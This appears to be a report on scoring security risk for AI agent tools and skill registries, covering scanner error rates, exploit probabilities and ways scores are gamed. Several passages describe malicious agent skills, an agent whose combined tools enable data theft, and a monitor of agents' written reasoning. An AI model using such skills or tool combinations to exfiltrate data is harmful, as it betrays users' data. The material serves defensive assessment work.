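Protocol weaknesses are common across servers, which makes the figure of 87% less striking. Missing authorisation alone occurs in 154 of the 191 servers with findings, so at least 81% of these servers have a protocol weakness. Knowing that a server has a tool weakness raises this probability by at most six percentage points, and server size could explain much of that difference. Among all 222 servers, including those without findings, the base rate is at least 69%.

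Even a strong association wouldn't prove that a chain exists. The missing authorisation and the command injection might affect different functions, with no way to get from one to the other. Establishing a chain requires tracing a path through the code or carrying out the attack.

### A score for a network of agents

Agents can also pass risk to one another. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a system for financial institutions that scores each agent and tracks which agents depend on which. They designed the score to keep an agent with many harmless tools from looking more dangerous than one with a few powerful ones, which can happen when a score adds up tools.

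An assessor rates the harm an agent could do, I, from 1 to 10, and its autonomy, A, from 1 to 5. Each tool gets points for its type: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for reversible changes and 5 for irreversible ones. The tool score, T, is the total of these points with a cap of 20. The agent's risk score is

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T,

which can't exceed 38. Agents with at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those with at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. The tier determines how much testing an agent needs. A Tier 1 agent must undergo tests with malicious instructions, while a Tier 3 agent needs only checks on its outputs.

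One of the 17 agents in the simulation, AG-17, indexes documents with 60 read-only tools and has I = 2 and A = 1. A plain sum would give it a score of 2 + 30 = 32, higher than the 30.5 for an agent that sends alerts about breached limits. With the cap and the weights, AG-17 scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3.

The cap limits the problem but causes saturation. Forty tools that only read internal data score 20 points, the same as four tools that make irreversible changes, and adding more tools that make irreversible changes doesn't raise the score. AG-17 still has the highest tool score of all 17 agents, ahead of an agent that executes trades and scores 13.

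The breadth of an agent's tools alone can raise its tier if its score is already near a boundary, and this happens to seven agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's own simulation. They also say they have proved that it can never happen, but their argument only covers agents whose score is otherwise close to zero. The tool term adds at most 8 points, which isn't enough to lift those agents out of Tier 3.

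| Agent | Score without tools | Score with tools | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-03 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 2 to 1 |
| AG-04 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 2 to 1 |
| AG-06 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 3 to 2 |
| AG-07 | 14.4 | 18.2 | 3 to 2 |
| AG-08 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 3 to 2 |
| AG-09 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 3 to 2 |
| AG-10 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 3 to 2 |

These tool scores may reflect how powerful the tools are as well as how many there are, but under the formula, the number of tools alone can produce a high score. If AG-03 had only tools that read internal data, 23 of them would raise its score from 24.0 to 28.6 and put it in Tier 1.

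### Blocking agents that depend on a failed one

The second part of the system is a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent reachable from it, meaning those that depend on it directly or through others, regardless of their risk scores. Blocking agents above a certain risk score instead would stop the most important agents even when nothing had failed.

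In the simulation, AG-01, which executes trades, fails. The system blocks the six agents that depend on it and leaves the other ten running. One of the six is AG-10, which receives data from AG-05, which depends on AG-01. The system blocks AG-10 even though it also uses a healthy agent, AG-04.

For reporting, the system also adds 15 points to an agent's score for each failed agent it depends on and 5 for each blocked one. AG-15's score therefore rises from 4.8 to 29.8, because it depends on AG-01, which failed, and on AG-05 and AG-10, which are blocked. But AG-05 and AG-10 are blocked only because AG-01 failed, so the score counts one failure three times. This resembles the error with shared steps in attack graphs. Checking only whether a failure is reachable avoids this error, because a second path to the same failure doesn't change the result.

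Reachability treats all connections alike, so an agent that copies one harmless field from AG-01 would be blocked just like one that relies on AG-01 for every decision. If most of a bank's agents depended on one central agent, that agent's failure would block nearly all of them. The graph also relies on developers to declare their agents' connections. If two agents share a database and nobody has declared this, a failure could spread between them without the system detecting it.

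The simulation can't show how well the method works in practice. The system blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure because its rule is defined that way. A separate monitor, which looks for changes in agents' written reasoning, flagged all seven failed or blocked agents and none of the other ten, but Narayanan and Nagaraj had inserted large artificial changes into only those seven, using random vectors in place of real reasoning.

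For Tier 1 agents, the monitor compares 100 recent records with a baseline of 500. When its threshold was set by comparing two halves of the baseline, it wrongly flagged about 90% of normal Tier 1 agents, because that method doesn't account for how noisy a sample of 100 is. Setting the threshold with samples of the sizes the monitor compares removed these false alarms in the simulation.

Neither part of the system would detect the danger in agent E. If sending a message counts as irreversible, its three tools have a tool score of 0.5 + 1 + 5 = 6.5 and add 2.6 points to its risk score. They would add the same total if split among three separate agents, where the theft would be impossible. The dependency graph shows agent E as a single node, so the path between its tools doesn't appear. An assessor could still give the agent a high impact rating, but only after recognising what the tools can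 do together.

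## From unreliable findings to calibrated probabilities

The calculations so far have treated every finding as a real flaw and every probability as known. In practice, scanners miss real flaws and flag harmless code, and few people know how often a real flaw leads to a break-in. These errors carry into the system score, and in large systems they alone can push it to the top of the scale.

### How often scanners disagree

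ClawHub, a registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, runs three scanners on each skill. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in text and code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what the instructions could lead an agent to do. Koc and colleagues compared the results for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged only 468.

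The scanners agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, although their raw rate of agreement is high. VirusTotal and the static analyser gave the same answer for 87% of skills, but mainly because each leaves more than 90% of skills unflagged. If their flags were unrelated, they would both flag about 343 skills, and they both flagged 586. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is 0.054 for this pair and at most 0.082 for any pair.

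Some of this disagreement comes from specialisation. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the skills that ClawHub judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal flagged 13%. But ClawHub's verdicts can't show which scanner is right, because a language model produced them with the scanners' results as input. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have an interest in attributing the disagreement to specialisation rather than error.

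*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides a more independent check. Two annotators judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved disagreements by discussion. The next table compares the scanners' results with these judgements. Recall is the share of skills worth flagging that a scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other skills that it flags.

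| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analyser | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The annotators flagged 24.2% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates describe a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could find in an archive, and they may differ for the whole registry. The annotators flagged anything that deserved human review, a much broader category than the malware VirusTotal looks for.

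### A perfect result on one test and a poor one on another

SkillFortify is a scanner that checks whether a skill could do more than it declares. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested it on a purpose-built set of 540 skills. SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the 270 harmless ones.

*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then tested SkillFortify on skills from many public collections. On a random sample of these, SkillFortify wrongly flagged 42.1% of the harmless skills and caught 55.3% of the malicious ones. It did worse on skills from three particular collections, wrongly flagging 49.9% of the harmless ones and catching 25.3% of the malicious ones.

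The harmless skills probably explain much of the difference. Bhardwaj generated them to contain no malicious behaviour, and acknowledges that real skills, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. In the second test, the scanners received only each skill's main instruction file. This could have lowered SkillFortify's recall, but it is a less obvious explanation for the false alarms.

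Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless skills in the same random sample, but it caught just 6.5% of the malicious ones.

Suppose an agent uses ten harmless skills, and false alarms are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is:

- 1 − (1 − 0.421)¹⁰ = 99.6% with SkillFortify
- 1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰ = 3.9% with Cisco's scanner

At SkillFortify's error rate, a gate that blocks any agent with a flagged skill would block almost every harmless agent of this size. Such an agent would have 4.2 false flags on average, which would total 63 points if each counted as a high finding worth 15. Even at an error rate of 0.4%, an agent with 100 harmless skills has a 33% chance of at least one false flag.

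### Turning a flag into a probability

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends on the scanner's recall r and false-positive rate f, and on the base rate b, which is the share of all skills that are malicious. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(malicious, given a flag) = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Bhardwaj cites a survey of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, a base rate of 0.16%. With the error rates above, Cisco's scanner would catch about 10 of the 157 and wrongly flag about 393 of the others, so only about 2.5% of its flags would be correct.

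However, base rates vary greatly. During a wave of attacks in early 2026, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 11.9%. The next table shows how much the base rate matters. It includes SkillGate, which uses pattern rules to find suspicious passages and a language model to judge them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured its error rates in *SkillGate* on a different set of skills, so the table shouldn't be used to rank the scanners.

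| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Flag is right at a base rate of 0.16% | At 1% | At 11.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | 55.3% | 42.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 15% |
| Cisco | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14% | 69% |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 9.8% | 41% | 90% |

In SkillGate's test set, 9.1% of skills were malicious, and about 87% of the scanner's flags were correct. With the same error rates, nine out of ten flags would be wrong at the lowest base rate in the table.

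The absence of a flag is also evidence, though sometimes very weak. If 11.9% of skills are malicious, a skill that SkillGate doesn't flag has a 3.1% chance of being malicious. A skill that Cisco's scanner doesn't flag still has an 11.3% chance, so a buyer learns almost nothing from that result.

When two scanners flag the same skill, their findings are easiest to combine using odds. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies the odds by r/f, which is about 68 for SkillGate and 16 for Cisco's scanner. At a base rate of 1%, two flags would therefore raise the probability to 92%, but only if the scanners make their mistakes independently. SkillGate's most common false alarm is encoded text in harmless documentation. If Cisco's scanner reacted to the same text every time, the probability would stay at 41%, the same as after SkillGate's flag alone.

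The result is only the chance that a finding is real. To get the chance of a break-in, an assessor must also estimate how often a real flaw of this kind leads to one. If a critical finding has a 67% chance of being real, and real flaws of this kind lead to a break-in 40% of the time, the finding contributes 0.67 × 0.40 = 0.27 instead of 0.40.

### How EPSS estimates exploitation

For published software vulnerabilities, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) supplies part of this missing estimate. Each day, it estimates the probability that someone will observe an attack using each vulnerability within the next 30 days. The first version used only 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Later versions use machine learning. The model's inputs include the vendor, the vulnerability's age and CVSS metrics, online mentions,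 and whether anyone has published exploit code. Its training data comes from security companies that monitor attacks on their customers.

Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited vulnerabilities above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. Empirical Security builds the model, so the test is not independent. The measure covers only ranking. The company says it also improved calibration but gives no figure.

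In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested version 4 independently at the University of Milan. They took 38,368 vulnerabilities published in 2025 and looked up the scores each one had 30 days after publication. They then selected the 5% with the highest EPSS scores and the 5% with the highest CVSS scores, and checked which vulnerabilities CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) over the next 180 days.

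Of the 40 vulnerabilities CISA added, the EPSS list contained 16 and the CVSS list 5. So many vulnerabilities shared a CVSS score of 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule favouring earlier publication filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. Even the best possible choice among the tied vulnerabilities would have found only 9.

EPSS's advantage disappeared in a smaller group of 11 from early 2026, where the CVSS list included 4 and the EPSS list included 3. Different tie-breaking could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. In 2025, 21 of the 40 were on neither list. The study shows how useful the two rankings are for choosing what to examine first, but not whether EPSS probabilities are accurate, because EPSS predicts a different event from appearing in CISA's catalogue within 180 days.

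Outsiders can't easily check the EPSS model because FIRST, which publishes it, doesn't release the data or code (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025), although a paper describes the general method. According to CERT/CC, the supply of free data also depends on a few members and could stop at any time.

EPSS also doesn't cover many findings in AI tools. A malicious skill or an excessive permission usually has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so it gets no EPSS score. The same is true of the combination of tools in agent E.

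### Combining EPSS scores

EPSS scores are probabilities, so FIRST's *What is EPSS?* suggests combining them to estimate the threat to a server, a network or a whole company. It uses the probabilistic union, which assumes independence. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with CVSS, whose scores for several vulnerabilities can't be combined.

This use of the union is better justified than applying it to severities, but it still saturates. A company with 100 vulnerabilities at 5% each gets a combined probability of 99.4%.

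Small changes in the model can also have large effects. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one vulnerability's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 came out. If a server had 100 vulnerabilities that all changed this way, its estimated chance of exploitation would have risen overnight from 4% to 51%. One vulnerability doesn't show how common such jumps were, but a publisher that builds system scores on EPSS should record the version it used.

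The union can also combine probabilities over time, as Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS* explains. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) uses this idea in a metric called LEV, which estimates the probability that exploitation of a vulnerability has already been observed. Mell and Spring wanted to correct a known weakness in EPSS, which ignores past exploitation and therefore gives scores that are too low to vulnerabilities attackers have already used.

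LEV uses a vulnerability's past EPSS scores, taken at 30-day intervals, to calculate the chance that attackers have exploited it at least once. A vulnerability that scored 2% in each of 24 periods has an LEV of 1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%. The sum of the LEV values for many vulnerabilities estimates how many of them attackers have exploited, which can reveal whether a list of known exploited vulnerabilities is missing many entries.

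Mell and Spring suggest prioritizing repairs by the highest of three numbers: the EPSS score, the LEV value, and 1 if the vulnerability is on a list of known exploited ones. This makes sense for setting priorities, but it mixes past exploitation with future risk. A value of 1 means that attackers have used the vulnerability somewhere, not that they will certainly use it next month, so it doesn't belong in a union of future risks.

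Mell and Spring say that LEV's margin of error is unknown because testing it would require data on exploitation that isn't public. They treat the totals as lower bounds, but LEV could also be too high. Suppose that, among vulnerabilities with a certain description, the same 2% attract attackers every month and the other 98% never do. EPSS would correctly give every vulnerability in the group a 2% probability each month. Over 24 months, LEV would combine these into a probability of 38%, but attackers would have exploited only 2% of the group.

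### When findings depend on each other

The simplest kind of dependence is duplication. If two scanners report the same critical flaw under different names, the union gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 64%, although the true chance is still 40%. Copied code creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 8,414 records of malicious skills, but only 7,539 had distinct contents, and these fell into 4,588 families of similar structure. An assessor should merge duplicate reports before combining probabilities.

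Different flaws can also have the same root cause, such as an outdated library that several tools use, or share steps in an attack path. An assessor who knows nothing about these connections can still set limits on the probability that at least one attack succeeds. It is at least the probability of the most likely attack and at most the sum of all the attacks' probabilities, capped at 1.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D |
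|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability if findings are independent | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.908 | 0.99999 |
| Highest possible probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

On the example servers, the lower limit is the score of the worst finding, and the upper limit is the capped sum divided by 100. These two rules therefore give the lowest and highest probabilities that dependence between findings allows. The range for server C is wide, but an assessor can often narrow it. If one successful attack makes others more likely, as is usual when they share a cause, the true probability lies between the lower limit and the figure calculated by assuming independence.

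A common-cause model gives a single estimate instead of a range. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable attacker targets a server this year, and no attack can succeed otherwise. To keep each finding's overall probability the same, an attack through a critical flaw must succeed 80% of the time when there is an attacker, because 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. The corresponding figures are 30% for a high finding, 10% for a medium one and 2% for a low one. If these attacks are independent once an attacker has arrived, the chance of a break-in on server C is

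0.50 × (1 − 0.20² × 0.70⁴ × 0.90¹⁰ × 0.98²⁰) = 0.499.

Server D gets 0.500, server A 0.40 and server B 0.28. The probability can't exceed 50% however many flaws a server has, so C and D are even closer together than under the ordinary union. In this model, their chances of at least one break-in really are almost equal.

The model also changes which repairs look worthwhile. Fixing one of C's two critical flaws lowers its probability only from 0.499 to 0.494. Halving the chance that an attacker targets C, perhaps by taking it off the public internet, lowers the probability to 0.249. But the 50% chance of being targeted is an estimate, and a different figure would change the ceiling on C's probability.

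### Testing whether probabilities are right

Assessors can check their probabilities only by comparing them with what happens later. To draw a reliability curve, they group systems by stated probability, then plot the share of each group that attackers broke into against that probability. If the points lie on the diagonal, the assessor is well calibrated, and if they fall below it, the stated probabilities were too high.

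The Brier score measures accuracy as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose 80 of 100 servers each have a 5% chance of a break-in and the other 20 each have an 80% chance. The next table shows the expected scores of three assessors.

| Assessor | Stated probabilities | Expected Brier score |
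|---|---|---|
| Gives every server the average | 20% for all | 0.160 |
| Ranks servers correctly but halves the risk | 2.5% and 40% | 0.103 |
| Gives the true probabilities | 5% and 80% | 0.070 |

The first assessor is perfectly calibrated but gets the worst score, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination. A reliability curve is a useful supplement because it would reveal the second assessor's mistake at once.

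Doubling every probability easily corrects the second assessor's mistake. More generally, a publisher can recalibrate a score by recording how often incidents followed each value in the past and using those frequencies as the new probabilities. Recalibration can't restore lost discrimination. Servers C and D both have a capped sum of 100, so any recalibration would give them the same probability.

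Rare events make the Brier score hard to interpret. In the 2025 data that Martinuz and Ceravolo used, only about 0.1% of the vulnerabilities entered CISA's catalogue. A forecaster who gave every vulnerability a probability of 0 would have scored about 0.001, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge. A better measure is how much a forecast improves on giving every vulnerability the average rate.

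Tests of rare events also need a lot of data. If 100 servers each have a 2% chance of a break-in, there is a 13% chance that attackers break into none of them. A publisher who saw no break-ins couldn't conclude that 2% was too high.

### Why probability isn't enough without loss

Even an accurate probability of a break-in isn't enough for a company to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose system X has a 40% chance each year of a break-in that costs $20,000, and system Y has a 2% chance of one that costs $400,000. A break-in is twenty times as likely on X, but both systems have an expected loss of $8,000 a year.

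Expected losses are also easier to combine than probabilities. If each incident adds its own cost, the total expected loss is the sum of probability times cost over all findings, whether or not the findings are independent. If each successful attack costs $10,000 and each finding allows at most one success, the expected loss is $21,000 for server C and $105,000 for server D. These totals have no upper limit, so C and D remain far apart even in the common-cause model. However, the sum is too high if the first break-in exposes everything and later ones do no further damage.

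A loss-exceedance curve gives the chance that a year's losses exceed each amount, so it shows how bad a bad year could be, which an average can't. The next table gives three points on the curves for X, Y and a company that owns both, assuming their incidents are independent.

| Chance of losing more than | System X | System Y | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40% | 2% | 41.2% |
| $100,000 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
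| $410,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

A company that could survive a loss of $20,000 but not one of $400,000 should worry more about Y, although the expected losses are equal.

For a real system with many findings, an assessor can draw the curve by simulation:

1. Decide at random whether each shared cause occurs this year, such as the arrival of a capable attacker.
2. Decide at random which attacks succeed, using probabilities that depend on those causes.
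3. Draw a cost for each incident from a range of plausible costs and add up the year's losses.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the total exceeds each amount.

Unlike the expected loss, the curve depends on how the findings are connected. A shared cause makes several incidents more likely to fall in the same year, which raises the chance of a very large loss. The costs are often harder to estimate than the probabilities, and the publisher of a skill registry can't know them for each user, but it could publish its probabilities and let each buyer add the costs.

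### Do system scores predict incidents?

For AI tools, most of the available evidence compares risk scores with other judgements, not with later attacks. In the ClawHub data, SkillSpector's average score was 22.1 for skills that the registry judged clean and 59.3 for those it judged suspicious. But SkillSpector reported no issues for 192 of the 206 skills judged malicious, and it gave a score of 100 to a clean skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files. The registry also used SkillSpector's results in reaching its verdicts, so the difference between the clean and suspicious averages may overstate how well the score works.

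A relationship found in one period may also not last. Xiong and Zhang tested whether features such as downloads and stars predict whether a skill will stay listed on ClawHub. Skills with more downloads were less likely to stay listed in a sample from March 2026, but more likely to stay listed among all skills listed in June. A security score based on popularity could fail in the same way, although staying listed is not the same as being safe.

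Older software offers a closer parallel. OpenSSF Scorecard is an automated tool that rates open-source projects from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), by Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, compared these ratings with the number of reported vulnerabilities in packages from two large registries, npm and PyPI. Its models explained only 9% to 12% of the variation, and packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Well-run, popular projects may attract more researchers and report more of the flaws they find, so this doesn't mean that good practices are harmful. The result shows that the number of reported vulnerabilities is a poor substitute for the number of attacks.

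Commercial security ratings score whole companies, largely from what is visible on the internet. In 2022, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with its own records of cyber incidents and insurance claims, and found a statistically significant correlation. This evidence is more relevant than a count of vulnerabilities because it uses actual incidents. But both companies had a commercial interest in the result. Bitsight sells the ratings, supplied them for the study and publicised the result, while Marsh McLennan earns money from cyber insurance.

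A correlation in a large sample can also be statistically significant but too weak to guide decisions about one company. Company size could explain part of the correlation, since larger companies have more systems for raters to find fault with and for attackers to target, much as large classes of code had both higher complexity scores and more bugs. A stronger test would record the ratings first, count the incidents that follow, and check whether the ratings predict them better than company size and industry do.

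## How scores are gamed and which rules resist

A score that predicts incidents well may stop doing so once it affects sales. If a marketplace hides servers with bad scores, developers gain from a better score whether or not their servers become safer.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it widely known.

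The damage depends on how large the errors in a measure can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true quantity plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law has only a weak effect. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, quality can fall as scores rise among the top scorers. Gaming can produce such large errors, since a server may get a perfect score if its developer leaves the worst code out of the scan.

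A developer can improve a score by changing the risk, the evidence or the bookkeeping. Rewriting a flawed function reduces the risk. Hiding flaws from a scanner changes the evidence, and the remedy is better scanners. Changing the bookkeeping means changing how people count, group, label and publish findings, and this is the kind of change that a combining rule can reward or discourage.

### The moves that each rule invites

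| Move | Where it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merge several flaws into one report | Sum | Server B reports its eight medium flaws as one, and its points fall from 40 to 5 |
| Add harmless components | Average per tool | Two tools with 40 and 0 points average 20, and two more clean tools lower the average to 10 |
| Split the system | Sum | Server C becomes five servers with 42 points each, instead of one at the cap of 100 |
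| Stop just inside a band | Severity labels | Under Palo Alto Networks' rule, an agent with one critical and five low risks has 150 points (Critical), and fixing one low risk gives 140 (High) |
| Declare a mitigation | AIVSS | A claim of strong safeguards lowers a score of 10.0 to 6.7 |
| Narrow the scan | Sum or worst finding | If a component with C's critical and high flaws stays out of the scan, C's total falls from 210 to 70 |
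| Fix only what moves the number | Worst finding | With ten high findings, fixing nine changes nothing, so the developer fixes none |

Many of these moves also have legitimate uses. Eight reports with one cause should become one report. Splitting server C into five parts reduces the risk for a user who needs only one of them, although a user who installs all five still has all 36 flaws.

Making the quickest repairs first isn't necessarily gaming either. Suppose a developer needs ten days to fix a critical flaw but can fix eight low-severity flaws in a day. If the score is a sum, fixing the low-severity flaws removes 8 points a day, while fixing the critical one removes an average of 4. Starting with the low-severity flaws is sensible if the points reflect the real risks, but it's a problem if they overstate how much minor flaws contribute.

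### What counts as one flaw

Merging reports is easy to defend because databases count flaws differently. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, organisations that register flaws should consider whether developers could fix each one independently. VulDB, another database, makes one entry if the same flaw affects several functions or fields of a product. Server B's eight findings could therefore honestly be recorded as eight entries in the CVE catalogue and one in VulDB.

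Another CVE rule is that conditions that cause harm only together should count as one vulnerability. This prevents a developer from splitting a serious flaw into milder parts. In FIRST's example of chained vulnerabilities, using the worst finding's score gives 7.8 instead of 8.8 if nobody reports the chain.

The people who count vulnerabilities often have an interest in the result, because many of the organisations that register them supply the affected products. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ManageEngine as of 12/18/2025* (2025) compared one supplier's CVSS choices with NIST's own, and 256 of 320 matched. For one flaw, the supplier rated the loss of availability low and NIST rated it high, so the supplier's score was 8.3 and NIST's was 8.8. Honest assessors disagree about as often, so the mismatches aren't evidence of gaming.

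### Four tests for a combining rule

A rule that resists these moves should pass four tests. In each, a higher score means more risk.

- **Merging and splitting:** a developer can't lower the score by merging several flaws into one report with the severity of the worst, or by splitting one report into several of equal severity.
- **Harmless additions:** adding a tool without flaws doesn't lower the score.
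- **Extra flaws:** adding a flaw to the existing code doesn't lower the score.
- **Duplicates:** reporting the same flaw twice doesn't change the score.

| Rule | Merging and splitting | Harmless additions | Extra flaws | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, capped sum, union or intensity | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Average per finding | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Average per tool (total points divided by number of tools) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
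| Root mean square times logarithm of the count, as in *MCP-in-SoS* | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Worst finding | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Taking the worst finding is the only rule that passes all four, but it gives servers A, C and D the same score. No formula that uses only the severities can pass all four and avoid this. Suppose that a single finding of severity x scores x, and that raising a severity never lowers the score. We then add a milder finding, y.

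1. An extra flaw can't lower the score, so the score is at least x.
2. Raising y to x can't lower the score either, and two findings of severity x must score x if duplicates change nothing. The score is therefore at most x.
3. The score must be exactly x, the severity of the worst finding.

The conflict arises because a list with two critical findings could describe two flaws or one flaw reported twice. An assessor has to decide which before applying the rule. If the assessor correctly merges duplicates and separates flaws that developers could fix independently, a sum or a union can pass all four tests.

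The union can also pass the merging test if a merged report has the combined probability. Server B's eight findings would become one finding with a probability of 34%, and the server's score would stay the same. This doesn't work with severity labels, because a merged report of medium flaws is usually still labeled "medium".

### When duplicates are a matter of degree

Many findings and tests overlap without being identical. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes benchmark weights that make similar tests share their influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to any items with a measurable distance between them, such as posts in a news feed.

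One version of their method links every pair of items closer together than a cut-off distance and groups items that have the same links. It gives each group an equal share of the weight and divides that share among the group's members. It then averages the weights over a range of cut-offs, so they don't depend on a single cut-off for what counts as a copy.

Suppose an average includes two refusal benchmarks 0.1 apart and one truthfulness benchmark more than 1 away from both. The weights are averaged over grouping cut-offs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Below 0.1, each benchmark is its own group and gets one third of the weight. Above 0.1, the refusal benchmarks form one group and share half. Truthfulness gets 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 48% of the weight, and the refusal benchmarks share 52%. With 100 refusal benchmarks, all 0.1 apart, their combined share would be only 55%, compared with 99% if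 every benchmark counted equally.

This method suits averages of test results better than lists of flaws. The weights always add up to 1, so five times as many flaws of the same kinds would not raise the score. The result also depends on the measure of distance, so a developer would have a reason to argue that all of a server's flaws are alike. Berriaud and colleagues leave the measure open but say people should choose it transparently.

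### Why splitting a system is harder to prevent

The five parts of server C still have 210 points between them, so a buyer who adds up the scores of everything an agent uses gets the same total as before the split. Adding scores doesn't work for agent E, because its three tools are dangerous only together. A correct rule must give the whole agent a higher score than the sum of its tools' scores. Publishing the tools as three separate servers then removes the extra points, even if every user connects all three.

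Insurance regulators face a related conflict. They often require that a merged company need no more capital than its parts did separately. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that this condition can allow the risk of a shortfall to rise after a merger. An assessor of AI tools can avoid the conflict by scoring the set of tools that one agent loads instead of the package that one developer publishes.

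### Choosing which results to publish

A well-documented recent dispute over gamed scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants of their models and published only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

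Choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good. To check this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the highest score. If the reported margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

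Arena's objection to the simulated gains is more convincing. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 variants gains about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 gains about 50. Arena points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ in quality. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

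New votes remove luck, but companies still gain an advantage by choosing the variant that Arena's voters like. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues fear that it rewards models tuned to the leaderboard. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

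Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) still allows companies to test several private variants and withdraw them. But once a model is public, nobody can stop its test, and a score based on earlier private votes counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further and publish every result permanently.

Companies can also choose among assessors. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes rating shopping, in which a firm approaches several credit rating agencies and hires the one that offers the best rating. Skill developers could easily do the same, since 98.7% of the flagged skills on ClawHub had a clean result from at least one other scanner.

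### Disputes over what a security rating includes

Companies that sell security ratings have to decide which computers belong to the rated company. Forrester's *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay* lists two frequent complaints, that raters attribute assets to the wrong company and that disputing a rating is tedious. An honest correction and an attempt to hide a weak network can look the same to the rater, because both are requests to exclude assets from the rating.

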